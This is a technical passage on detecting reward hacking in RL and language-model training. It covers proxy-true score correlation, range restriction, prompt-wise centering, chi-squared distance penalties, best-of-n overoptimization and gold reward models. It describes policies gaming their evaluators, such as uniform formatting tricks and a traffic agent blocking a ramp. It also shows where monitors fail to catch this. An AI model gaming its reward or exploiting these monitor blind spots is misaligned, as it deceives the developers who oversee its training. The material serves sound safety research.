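A correlation from a small sample varies by chance, so a tracker needs enough pairs at each checkpoint to tell a real drop from noise. The standard approximation converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], whose standard error is 1/√(n − 3) for n independent pairs. For a drop to equal two standard errors, each of the two checkpoints being compared needs about this many pairs:

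| Drop | Pairs per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.84 to 0.61 (the whole fall with GPT-4) | 34 |
| 0.84 to 0.69 (the GPT-4 alarm) | 60 |
| 0.79 to 0.67 (the Llama alarm) | 121 |

Akter and colleagues had 300 labeled summaries. If these were spread evenly over the eight summarization conditions and ten checkpoints, each run would have fewer than four per checkpoint, or seven or eight with the two model sizes combined. If the reported correlations were calculated from so few pairs, chance alone could explain the whole fall from 0.84 to 0.61. The team may have collected other human scores for these curves, but the paper doesn't mention any.

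The general pattern is still credible because it also appears in machine translation, where researchers have compared automatic metrics with human ratings for decades. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) examines the effects of using the same metric both to choose translations and to evaluate them. It cites earlier work in which choosing translations by a neural metric inflated that metric's scores and reduced its correlation with human judgments. Optimization can therefore weaken the correlation in text, but it's much less clear how large a drop should count as an alarm.

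### When every score rises by the same amount

Correlation can also mislead when there are plenty of labels. Suppose people grade six answers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a judge initially gives the same grades. The policy then learns a formatting trick that adds three points to the judge's grade without improving the answer. At first it uses the trick on every second answer, which lowers the correlation. Later it uses the trick on all of them, and the correlation returns to 1 even though every grade is three points too high.

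| Stage | Judge's grades | Mean grade minus mean quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tricks | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trick on half the answers | 5, 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| Trick on every answer | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 3 | 1.00 |

The correlation drops by 0.34 halfway through, then recovers completely once every response uses the hack. At that point the hack adds the same constant to every score, which shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the differences from the mean in Pearson's formula unchanged. A developer who checks the correlation only at the end would conclude that the judge works perfectly.

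This is a serious weakness because reward hacking is defined by average scores, which do not affect correlation. Correlation detects hacking only when some outputs are hacked more than others. Many hacks are uneven, especially while a policy is still learning them, but a habit such as putting headers on everything may affect all outputs equally.

The developer can fix this by also tracking the gap between the judge's mean score and the human raters' mean score, if both use the same ten-point scale. In two cases that Akter and colleagues describe, the judge gave nearly the same score to a repetitive answer full of bullet points (8.2) and a clear summary (8.1). People gave them 5.1 and 7.9, so the gaps were 3.1 and 0.2.

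If the two scores use different scales, the developer can fit a line J = a + bH to the baseline answers and use it to predict the proxy score from the true one. The gap is then the mean of J minus the mean that the line predicts. In the example above, a is 0 and b is 1, so the gap grows from 0 to 1.5 to 3.

The RL ensemble had a check on score levels because its specification-gaming detector tracks the ratio of proxy to true reward. The language-model ensemble has no equivalent. A ratio only makes sense when zero means "none", as with points or distance, so it doesn't suit grades, where an 8 isn't four times as good as a 2. Tracking the mean gap between proxy and true scores instead would restore the check.

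### When quality becomes more uniform

A falling correlation doesn't have to mean hacking. Suppose a judge's grade is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. Writing σ_H for the standard deviation of quality and σ_e for that of the error, the correlation is

r = σ_H / √(σ_H² + σ_e²)

If quality varies with a standard deviation of 1.55 points, the correlation is 0.84. Suppose training works and the policy stops writing bad answers, so the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.77. The correlation then drops to 0.61, even though the judge is as accurate as before. Halving the spread of quality therefore reproduces the entire fall seen with GPT-4 without any reward hacking.

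Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is common wherever people use correlations. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compares a new body sensor with a reference device on healthy young adults. The participants' blood oxygen after exercise ranged from 96% to 99%, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points. The study attributes its low correlation for blood oxygen to this narrow range and notes that changing one of the twenty readings by a few points would noticeably change the result.

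Selecting people by ability has the same effect. The psychologist Cyril Burt, cited in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a fallacy to judge an admissions exam by how well it predicts the ranking of the candidates it admitted, since the weakest candidates are no longer there. Training a language model similarly removes the answers that were easiest to tell apart. In machine translation, too, metrics generally do worse when researchers compare only the best systems, as *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports.

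The opposite error is also possible, because a single terrible output widens the range of scores and can hide a problem among the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) repeatedly drew samples of ten from 22 English–German translation systems. Whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier, every metric had a correlation above 0.97 with human ratings. If a policy occasionally writes gibberish that both the judge and the human raters reject, those answers could keep the correlation high while the policy games the judge in its other answers.

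To repair this, the tracker has to compare like ranges. One way is to select baseline answers whose human scores are spread as widely as those at the current checkpoint, and compute the baseline correlation from them. Another is to estimate what the current correlation would be if quality still had its old spread:

r_adjusted = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here u is the baseline standard deviation of H divided by the current one. With u = 2 and r = 0.61, the adjusted correlation is 0.84, so the apparent drop disappears. The formula assumes that neither the line relating J to H nor the size of the errors has changed, so it tests whether a narrower range of H alone could explain the drop. *Locally structured correlation (LSC) plots describe inhomogeneity*, a paper on correlations in health data, points to several such corrections but reports that researchers haven't settled on a definitive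 solution.

The same paper notes that the statisticians Bland and Altman recommend regression over correlation when ranges are restricted. A tracker would therefore use the fitted line J = a + bH again and measure how far scores scatter around it. If quality becomes more uniform, the scatter stays at one point. If the policy games the judge unevenly, the scatter grows. Doubling it to two points while quality keeps its original spread also gives a correlation of 0.61, so measuring the scatter separates two cases that the correlation alone can't.

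Akter and colleagues don't report the spread of human scores at each checkpoint, so nobody can apply these corrections to their runs. But they have evidence that gaming caused at least part of the fall in correlation. When the detectors triggered countermeasures such as a penalty for exploitative formatting, the correlation was 0.82 instead of 0.61, and the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. Extra computing without the detectors gave a correlation of only 0.65. If a narrower range of scores had caused the whole drop, a formatting penalty shouldn't restore the correlation. Some of the recovery could be automatic, though, because the penalty directly lowers the scores of flagged answers.

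Their error analysis also shows that low correlation can trigger false alarms in RL. Of 50 false alarms they examined by hand, 18% came from agents whose correlations were low because they were bad at the task. An agent that almost never succeeds has a true score that barely varies, which may explain the low correlation.

### When each prompt has its own zero

Reward models add a problem that game scores don't have, because training with the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) puts it formally, a reward model r(x, y) and another model

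r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fit the comparisons equally well, whatever value C(x) takes for each prompt x. A score of 6 on one prompt may therefore mean a worse answer than a score of 2 on another.

Suppose there are two prompts, with three answers to each:

| Prompt | Human scores | Reward model's scores | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
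| Hard question | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 |

The reward model ranks the answers to each question perfectly, but pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of −0.81 because the question with the better answers happens to have the lower constant. The constants stay fixed while the reward model is frozen, but the pooled correlation can still move if the mix of prompts changes between checkpoints. This could trigger an alarm even though neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore recommends testing reward models on held-out comparisons, calibration and later behavior rather than treating their raw scores as absolute measures.

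The judges in Akter and colleagues' study graded answers against fixed rubrics, so their scores don't have this mathematical freedom. Pooling scores across prompts can still mislead, because some prompts are harder than others. DiIanni and Deutsch demonstrate this with a deliberately useless translation metric that uses only the source sentence. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its correlation with human scores within sentences is zero. On English–German data from a 2024 competition, it still had a pooled correlation of 0.262 and ranked 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of the widely used BLEU at 0.149. A judge that based its scores only on how hard each question seemed could also have a misleadingly high pooled correlation.

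Centering by prompt fixes both problems. For each prompt, the tracker subtracts the mean reward from each reward and the mean human score from each human score. In the example above, the rewards and human scores for each question both become −1, 0 and 1, and the pooled correlation is 1. DiIanni and Deutsch do something very similar by correlating the differences between translations of the same sentence. The two methods give identical results when every prompt has the same number of answers. They also added a different random constant to the scores for each sentence, and of the four measures they tested, only the ordinary pooled correlation got worse.

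Averaging separate correlations for each prompt would also remove the constants, but it is noisier because a prompt usually has only a few answers. If all of them are perfect except one with a trivial error, that error dominates the prompt's correlation. Centering the scores before pooling them keeps a trivial error small compared with serious errors on other prompts.

Subtracting the prompt's mean score requires at least two human-scored answers per prompt, because with only one the result is always zero. A monitoring run may have only one such answer per prompt from each checkpoint. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating translation metrics, describes a measure based on the score difference between two systems on the same item. A developer can treat two checkpoints as the two systems. For each prompt, they subtract the first checkpoint's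 score from the current checkpoint's score, once using the reward model's scores and once using the human raters' scores. The constant C(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt.

Suppose the reward model's scores rise by 3, 2 and 4 points on three prompts between two checkpoints, while the human scores change by 0, +1 and −1. The mean reward gain is 3 and the mean human gain is 0, so the proxy score has risen without any rise in average quality. The correlation between the gains is −1, because the reward rose most where the answer got worse and least where it improved. The developer has to use the same prompts at both checkpoints, and needs more than three because each human gain combines the noise of two human scores.

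## Distance from a trusted policy

Correlation tracking needs fresh true scores at every checkpoint, and for text those scores usually come from people. Without any human scores, developers can instead measure how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy they already trust. A proxy score tends to work on ordinary behavior and fail on strange behavior, so a policy that stays close to the reference policy should have few chances to exploit the proxy.

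### Why a good proxy fails under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. A few autonomous cars drive among human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The designers want short commutes and use the average speed of all cars as the proxy. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an RL agent trained on average speed learned to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. This blocked the cars behind it, so cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic. Average speed rose, while the commutes of the cars on the ramp grew without limit.

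Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so no amount of ordinary driving data would have revealed the flaw. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in language models. Strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator scores these answers mostly on superficial features.

In the preprint *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true score. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is *unhackable* if the robot must either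 clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between, because a policy with a higher proxy score is then never worse for the owner.

The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores are 0.9 and 0, but the true scores are 0.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. This is an example of the general result mentioned earlier, that a proxy is safe only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true score does. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and randomizing makes it possible to change those frequencies by tiny amounts in any combination. Unless the proxy's weights agree with the true score's, some small change raises one score and lowers the other.

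The definition is demanding because it counts every possible pair of policies, including pairs where no training run would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is still safe under limited optimization.

### A definition based on ordinary behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it fits the behavior they have in mind. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive Pearson correlation r with the true score over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. A correlation tracker follows the same statistic during training, but here a developer measures it once, on the reference policy. The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

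Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true score than the reference policy:

H(π) < H(π_ref)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. Requiring r to be positive excludes absurd proxies, such as the true score with its sign reversed. Optimizing that proxy would lower H, but people wouldn't normally call the result reward hacking.

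Like the strict definition above, this one doesn't cover a policy whose proxy score rises while its true score stays flat. Methods built on it protect against the true score ending up below its starting point, but they may miss training that fails to improve it.

Reward models usually meet the correlation requirement on familiar answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true score's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

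### Two ways to measure the distance

Comparing two policies requires a record of what each one does. The *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a. Formally,

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum over timesteps t of γᵗ × [1 if the policy is in s and takes a at time t, otherwise 0]

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later timesteps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's average score per step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of μ_π(s, a) times the pair's score. J(π) and H(π) stand for these averages below.

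Two standard distances between occupancy measures are

KL = Σ μ_π × ln(μ_π / μ_ref)

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

where the sums run over all state–action pairs and χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. Both are zero when the policies behave identically, but χ² grows much faster when a policy does something that the reference policy rarely does. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp and the trained policy spends 20%. Treating "stopped" and "not stopped" as the only two cases, KL is 0.43 and χ² is 3.6. If the reference policy stops only 0.1% of the time, KL doubles to 0.88, while χ² rises to 40. If it never stops, both are infinite.

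### How much the distance guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to prove a lower limit on the change in the true score. Let Z_J and Z_H be the proxy and true scores of a state–action pair, each with the reference policy's mean subtracted and then divided by the reference policy's standard deviation. The proof has four steps:

1. Define the proxy's error as e = Z_J − r × Z_H. Under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
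2. The trained policy's average error is Σ μ_π × e. Since Σ μ_ref × e is zero, this equals Σ (μ_π − μ_ref) × e.
3. Write each term as (√μ_ref × e) × ((μ_π − μ_ref) / √μ_ref). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the other, so the average error is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
4. The average error is also ΔJ − r × ΔH, where ΔJ and ΔH are the gains in proxy and true score over the reference policy, in standard deviations.

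Rearranging gives

ΔH ≥ [ΔJ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the square-root term is 0.6, and the true score must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the term is 1.2 and the lower bound falls to −0.25. The bound is zero when χ² is about 2.78.

A guarantee of −0.25 means that the true score can't have fallen by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the score may well have risen, the guarantee isn't evidence of hacking. As a diagnostic, the formula can therefore rule out hacking but can't show that it occurred.

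To clear a policy, a developer needs the proxy gain, χ² and r. Only r requires true scores, and only for the reference policy. The developer can also train for the guarantee directly by maximizing J(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_J × √(1 − r²) and σ_J is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A better proxy has a higher r, which makes the penalty weight λ smaller.

### Results in four settings

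Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on KL and χ² divergence in three simulators from earlier research on reward hacking, and in a small RLHF experiment. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage. In the glucose simulator, the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. Each reference policy in the simulators imitates an existing approach, such as a standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true score over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher scores are better.

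| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as above |
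| Trained on the true score | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

Without a penalty, every policy's true score ended far below its reference policy's. The occupancy penalty raised the true score above the reference policy's in all three simulators. Penalties on action probabilities clearly did so only in the traffic simulator. In the other two, they prevented this drop but left the true score roughly equal to the reference policy's.

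A penalty on action probabilities can fail because small changes in behavior add up. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving a good state for another state, from which it can't return, and training raises this chance to 2%. The KL between the old and new action probabilities is only about 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the change cuts the good state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities, at any scale, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

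The advantage of χ² over KL is less consistent. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result with the proxy, −10.24. Occupancy penalties also don't always outperform action penalties. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, worse than either action penalty.

Choosing the penalty strength also required the true score. In traffic, the policy scored −54.35 at a quarter of the best strength, nearly as bad as with no penalty. In glucose, it scored −113.3 at five times the best strength, which is worse than the reference policy. Too weak a penalty can't explain the glucose result, and the reference policy itself would have had no penalty, so the likely cause is imperfect training or a poor estimate of the distance. The result still counts as reward hacking under the definition, which can therefore include policies that got worse for reasons other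 than exploiting their evaluator.

### The worst reward that fits the data

A single correlation is compatible with many true scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all of them at once and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst. They solve for that worst case exactly, which gives a tighter guarantee:

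ΔH ≥ r × ΔJ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔJ²)

With r = 0.8 and ΔJ = 1, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.8 when χ² is 1, compared with 0.5 from the older formula. When χ² is 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. Both formulas cross zero when χ² equals ΔJ² / (1 − r²), so they give the same answer to a developer who only wants to know whether a policy is certainly no worse than its reference.

The study's finding about measurement matters more for diagnostics. Occupancy measures can't be summed directly in a simulator with many states, so both teams train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log of the ratio μ_π / μ_ref. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times. As a result, the discriminator underestimated the ratio, and the trained policy still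 visited states and took actions that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator more thoroughly substantially reduced this behavior.

In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy, and it found no unvisited pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events. This failure is dangerous in a monitor because a low reading could mean either that the policy is close to the reference or that the discriminator failed to detect the difference.

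Their policies had better worst-case scores than the earlier method's and similar true scores. The better worst-case scores are partly to be expected, because they trained the policies for that score. They also tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. These values don't measure how well the proxies work, so the guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least that high.

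### What changes for text

Distance is easier to measure for language models than for simulated robots. In ordinary RLHF, the state is a prompt from a dataset and the action is the whole answer. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, because the policy can't influence which prompts it gets, the distance between occupancy measures equals the average distance between the two policies' answer probabilities. Ordinary RLHF therefore doesn't have the problem found in the glucose simulator, where similar actions led to very different states.

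For KL, this remains true if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the words so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce it, so adding up the differences token by token captures all of the drift. By contrast, many combinations of meals and insulin doses can give a patient the same glucose reading. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of distance to differ again as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

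Measuring this distance for language models doesn't require a discriminator. The trained policy π and the trusted policy π_ref both give a probability for every token, so the log of the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for an answer y to a prompt x is the sum of the differences between their log probabilities for each token. Averaging this log ratio over the trained policy's answers estimates the KL divergence. Averaging the ratio itself and subtracting 1 estimates the χ² divergence, but this estimate is much noisier because a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate the average.

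The size of χ² is a more serious problem for the guarantee. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1. If a tuned model has a KL of 10 over 200-token answers, an average of only 0.05 per token, χ² is at least 22,025. With r = 0.8, the proxy score would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. Modest changes to each token therefore make the guarantee useless for long answers, even if the answers are better.

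A χ² penalty can still help in practice. Its main benefit in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment was reliability. They tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true score. Models tuned with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tried, and those five covered a hundredfold range. Models tuned with the KL penalty did so at only two strengths, about a factor of three apart. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare the tuned models with the reference model. The median win rate was only slightly higher with χ² (52.8%) than with KL (51.5%), but the five χ² runs all fell between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one of the five KL runs hacked its reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons.

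### From a penalty to an alarm

In RL, using distance as an alarm goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who treated the detection of reward hacking as anomaly detection. Their detectors compared a new policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy and flagged the new policy if the two differed too much. According to Skalse and colleagues, the same study found reward hacking in five of nine settings, and sometimes the change was sudden. The proxy and true scores rose together at first, then the true score collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An alarm would be useful in such cases because a developer who extrapolated from early training would have expected further improvement.

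As the glucose example shows, a weakness of these detectors is that a policy can keep its action probabilities close to the trusted policy's and still reach very different states. The detectors may also raise false alarms, since the policies in the other four settings presumably changed during training too, but without hacking.

For language models, the corresponding test is whether KL divergence from the reference model exceeds some limit. But KL divergence is sensitive to any change in wording, including harmless ones. If training teaches a model to begin its answers with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", KL divergence rises even if nothing else changes.

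A reward model's internal representation offers a way to ignore such differences. Before it gives a score, the reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Answers that the reward model processes similarly lie close together. Miao and colleagues (2024), who developed a reward model called InfoRM, look for trained answers that lie far from the reference model's answers in this space. Their *Cluster Separation Index* groups the trained policy's answers into clusters, finds the distance dᵢ from the center of each cluster to the nearest reference answer, and adds up

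CSI = Σ (number of answers in cluster i) × dᵢ

If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 5, the index is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59, and most of it comes from the 10 outliers. This is more informative than an average over wording because the developer can also use it to find which answers to look at.

The index depends on the reward model, which the policy may be hacking. If the reward model represents a fabricated proof much like a valid one, the proof's point may land among those of valid proofs and the index won't rise. Conversely, a model that learns to check its arithmetic might form a new cluster of better answers and raise the index without any hacking. The detector is therefore best suited to hacks that the reward model represents differently from ordinary answers but still scores highly.

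### Hacking and improvement at the same distance

Distance alone can't separate hacking from real improvement, and best-of-n sampling gives a clean demonstration. The policy writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If no two answers tie, the distance from the original policy depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1)

The last two columns show the gain in true score, in standard deviations, for two evaluators whose scores both have a correlation of 0.8 with the true score on the original policy's answers. The first evaluator's errors are spread evenly over all answers, and the proxy and true scores both follow a normal distribution. The second is more accurate on 99% of answers, with a correlation of 0.96, but the other 1% contain a trick that earns a proxy score about four standard deviations above average, although their true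 score is two below.

| n | KL | χ² | True gain, even errors | True gain, rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 31 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 127 | 2.26 | −1.60 |

At n = 256, the two policies have exactly the same KL and χ², and they started with the same correlation, but one is far better than the original policy and the other is far worse. No alarm based on these quantities could distinguish them at any threshold. The rare trick also reproduces the rise and collapse seen in RL, because it has little effect until n is large enough that the samples nearly always include an answer that uses it.

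The guarantee correctly refuses to clear either policy at n = 256, but it can also refuse to clear an obvious improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1 there are cases where a policy improves both scores and no policy ever gets a positive guarantee. One of their constructions, with r = 0.5, translates easily into prompts:

| | Share of reference answers | Share after training | True score | Proxy score |
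|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompt, working code | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding prompt, broken code | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Trivia prompt, any answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The trained policy always writes working code, which raises the true score by 0.82 standard deviations. The proxy gain is 0.41 and χ² is only 0.67, but the guarantee is −0.60. The correlation is low because the evaluator gives trivia answers too little credit compared with code. This error doesn't matter here because the policy can't turn a coding prompt into a trivia prompt.

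Centering the scores by prompt, as a correlation tracker should do anyway, solves this case. After the developer subtracts each prompt's average score under the reference policy, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 1 and the guarantee becomes exactly 0.82. Subtracting a constant for each prompt can't change how much a policy gains, because the mix of prompts stays the same. Centering would strengthen the guarantee for any reward model whose scores have a different zero point on each prompt.

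Centering can't help when the best behavior is far from the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true score raised it by 9.6 points, while the best distance penalty raised it by only 2.0. Part of that gap exists because the proxy omits political cost, but some good lockdown policies may also be unlike anything the reference policy does. In traffic and glucose, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true score, so staying close to the reference policy sacrificed much less of the gain there.

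Distance is most useful for deciding which answers people should grade. Developers can compute the probability ratio for every answer with almost no extra computation, then send reviewers the answers that training has made much more likely. In the best-of-256 example, the top 1% of answers by proxy score make up 92% of the answers the policy selects, with either evaluator. With even errors, those answers average more than two standard deviations better than usual, while with the rare trick they average two standard deviations worse. A reviewer could tell the two cases apart after reading a handful of these answers.

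## Where the true score comes from

A reviewer who reads a handful of flagged answers is supplying true scores, and every tool so far depends on somebody doing this at some stage. RL and language models differ most in how researchers get H, and there are five main sources:

| Source | How it produces H | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Code reads off a fact, such as whether the boat finished | Someone has to decide which fact matters |
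| Expert formula | Experts choose several such facts and weight them | Other experts might choose differently |
| Human labels | People grade or compare outputs | People are expensive and disagree |
| Gold reward model | A stronger reward model replaces the people | It may share the proxy's biases |
| Hidden tests | A program runs tests that the model never sees | The tests cover only what their author thought of |

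### Choosing an objective for a simulator

In a simulator, the hard part is agreeing on what H should be. Shihab and colleagues recruited five experts, who worked separately at first. A proposal passed only if at least four of them rated its relevance 4 or higher on a five-point scale and their ratings agreed well beyond chance. For the simulated applications, the experts also played users, developers and business owners to look for conflicts between these roles.

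This procedure is careful, but it can't determine what a system is for. Shihab and colleagues list conversion rate as a true objective, with click-through rate as its proxy, but in their simulated recommendation system the true objective is user satisfaction. A website can raise its conversion rate by pressuring people into purchases they regret, so anyone who cares about satisfaction would call conversion rate another proxy. The researchers acknowledge that their framework needs well-defined objectives and is less useful where people dispute them.

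Whether an alarm counts as correct can depend heavily on the formula for the true score. Akter and colleagues count as correct an alarm about an agent playing Breakout that tunneled through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around at the top, collecting points. They call this hacking because the agent made no progress toward completing the level. But points in Breakout come from breaking bricks, and breaking them all completes the level, so an agent that keeps scoring is making progress. Perhaps the formula counted completion only when the last brick was gone, in which case an agent halfway through a level would get no credit for completion.

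Some objectives combine several measurements, so the experts also had to agree on weights. Suppose H is 0.7 × completion + 0.3 × lives kept. An agent with 0.9 for completion and 0.3 for lives kept scores 0.72, while an agent with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.69. With equal weights, they score 0.60 and 0.75, so their order reverses.

Akter and colleagues checked whether such choices affected their results. They varied the weight on completing the task from 0.5 to 0.9 in the Atari games and the weight on distance from 0.4 to 0.8 in MuJoCo. Estimated hacking rates changed by at most 3.2%. If this means percentage points, the overall rate of 21.3% could have been between 18.1% and 24.5%. They describe the variation as 20%, but the ranges extend 0.2 either side of 0.7 and 0.6, which is about 30% of each weight, so the test was a little stricter than their description suggests.

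The result is reassuring about the weights, but it doesn't test whether the formulas measured the right things. The paper doesn't print the formulas, and the appendix it cites for them describes competing detectors instead. It's also unclear how the hacking rates were re-estimated, since new weights wouldn't change the labels experts had already given. The new estimates may have come from the detectors that use the true reward.

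### When the simulator doesn't contain the answer

RL researchers also study tasks where only a person knows the true reward. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) assume that a user can recognize good and unsafe behavior but should be asked as few questions as possible. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of how the environment works and uses it to invent behaviors. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels.

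ReQueST searches for four kinds of behavior for the user to label: those the reward model scores with high uncertainty, those it scores highly, those it scores poorly, and those unlike anything already labeled. The highly scored behaviors expose reward hacking. If the user labels one of them unsafe, the developer has found a flaw in the reward model before any agent could exploit it. In a navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods recognized none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

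When developers label behaviors because they have high proxy scores, the labeled sample covers a narrow range of those scores, which distorts their correlation with the true score. Developers therefore need a random sample to track the correlation and a targeted sample to find hacks.

In these experiments, a program that already knew the true reward simulated the users and answered the questions. This is a good way to measure how many questions a method needs, but the program's answers are more consistent than a person's would be. Language model researchers use a similar shortcut.

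### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how the true score changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. This takes far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. They therefore treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth and called it the *gold* model. The experiment had four steps:

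1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were held back for checking.
2. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.
3. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or RL.
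4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β), and the peak for RL at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, with a gain of 1.25. The gain would fall back to zero at a KL of 25.

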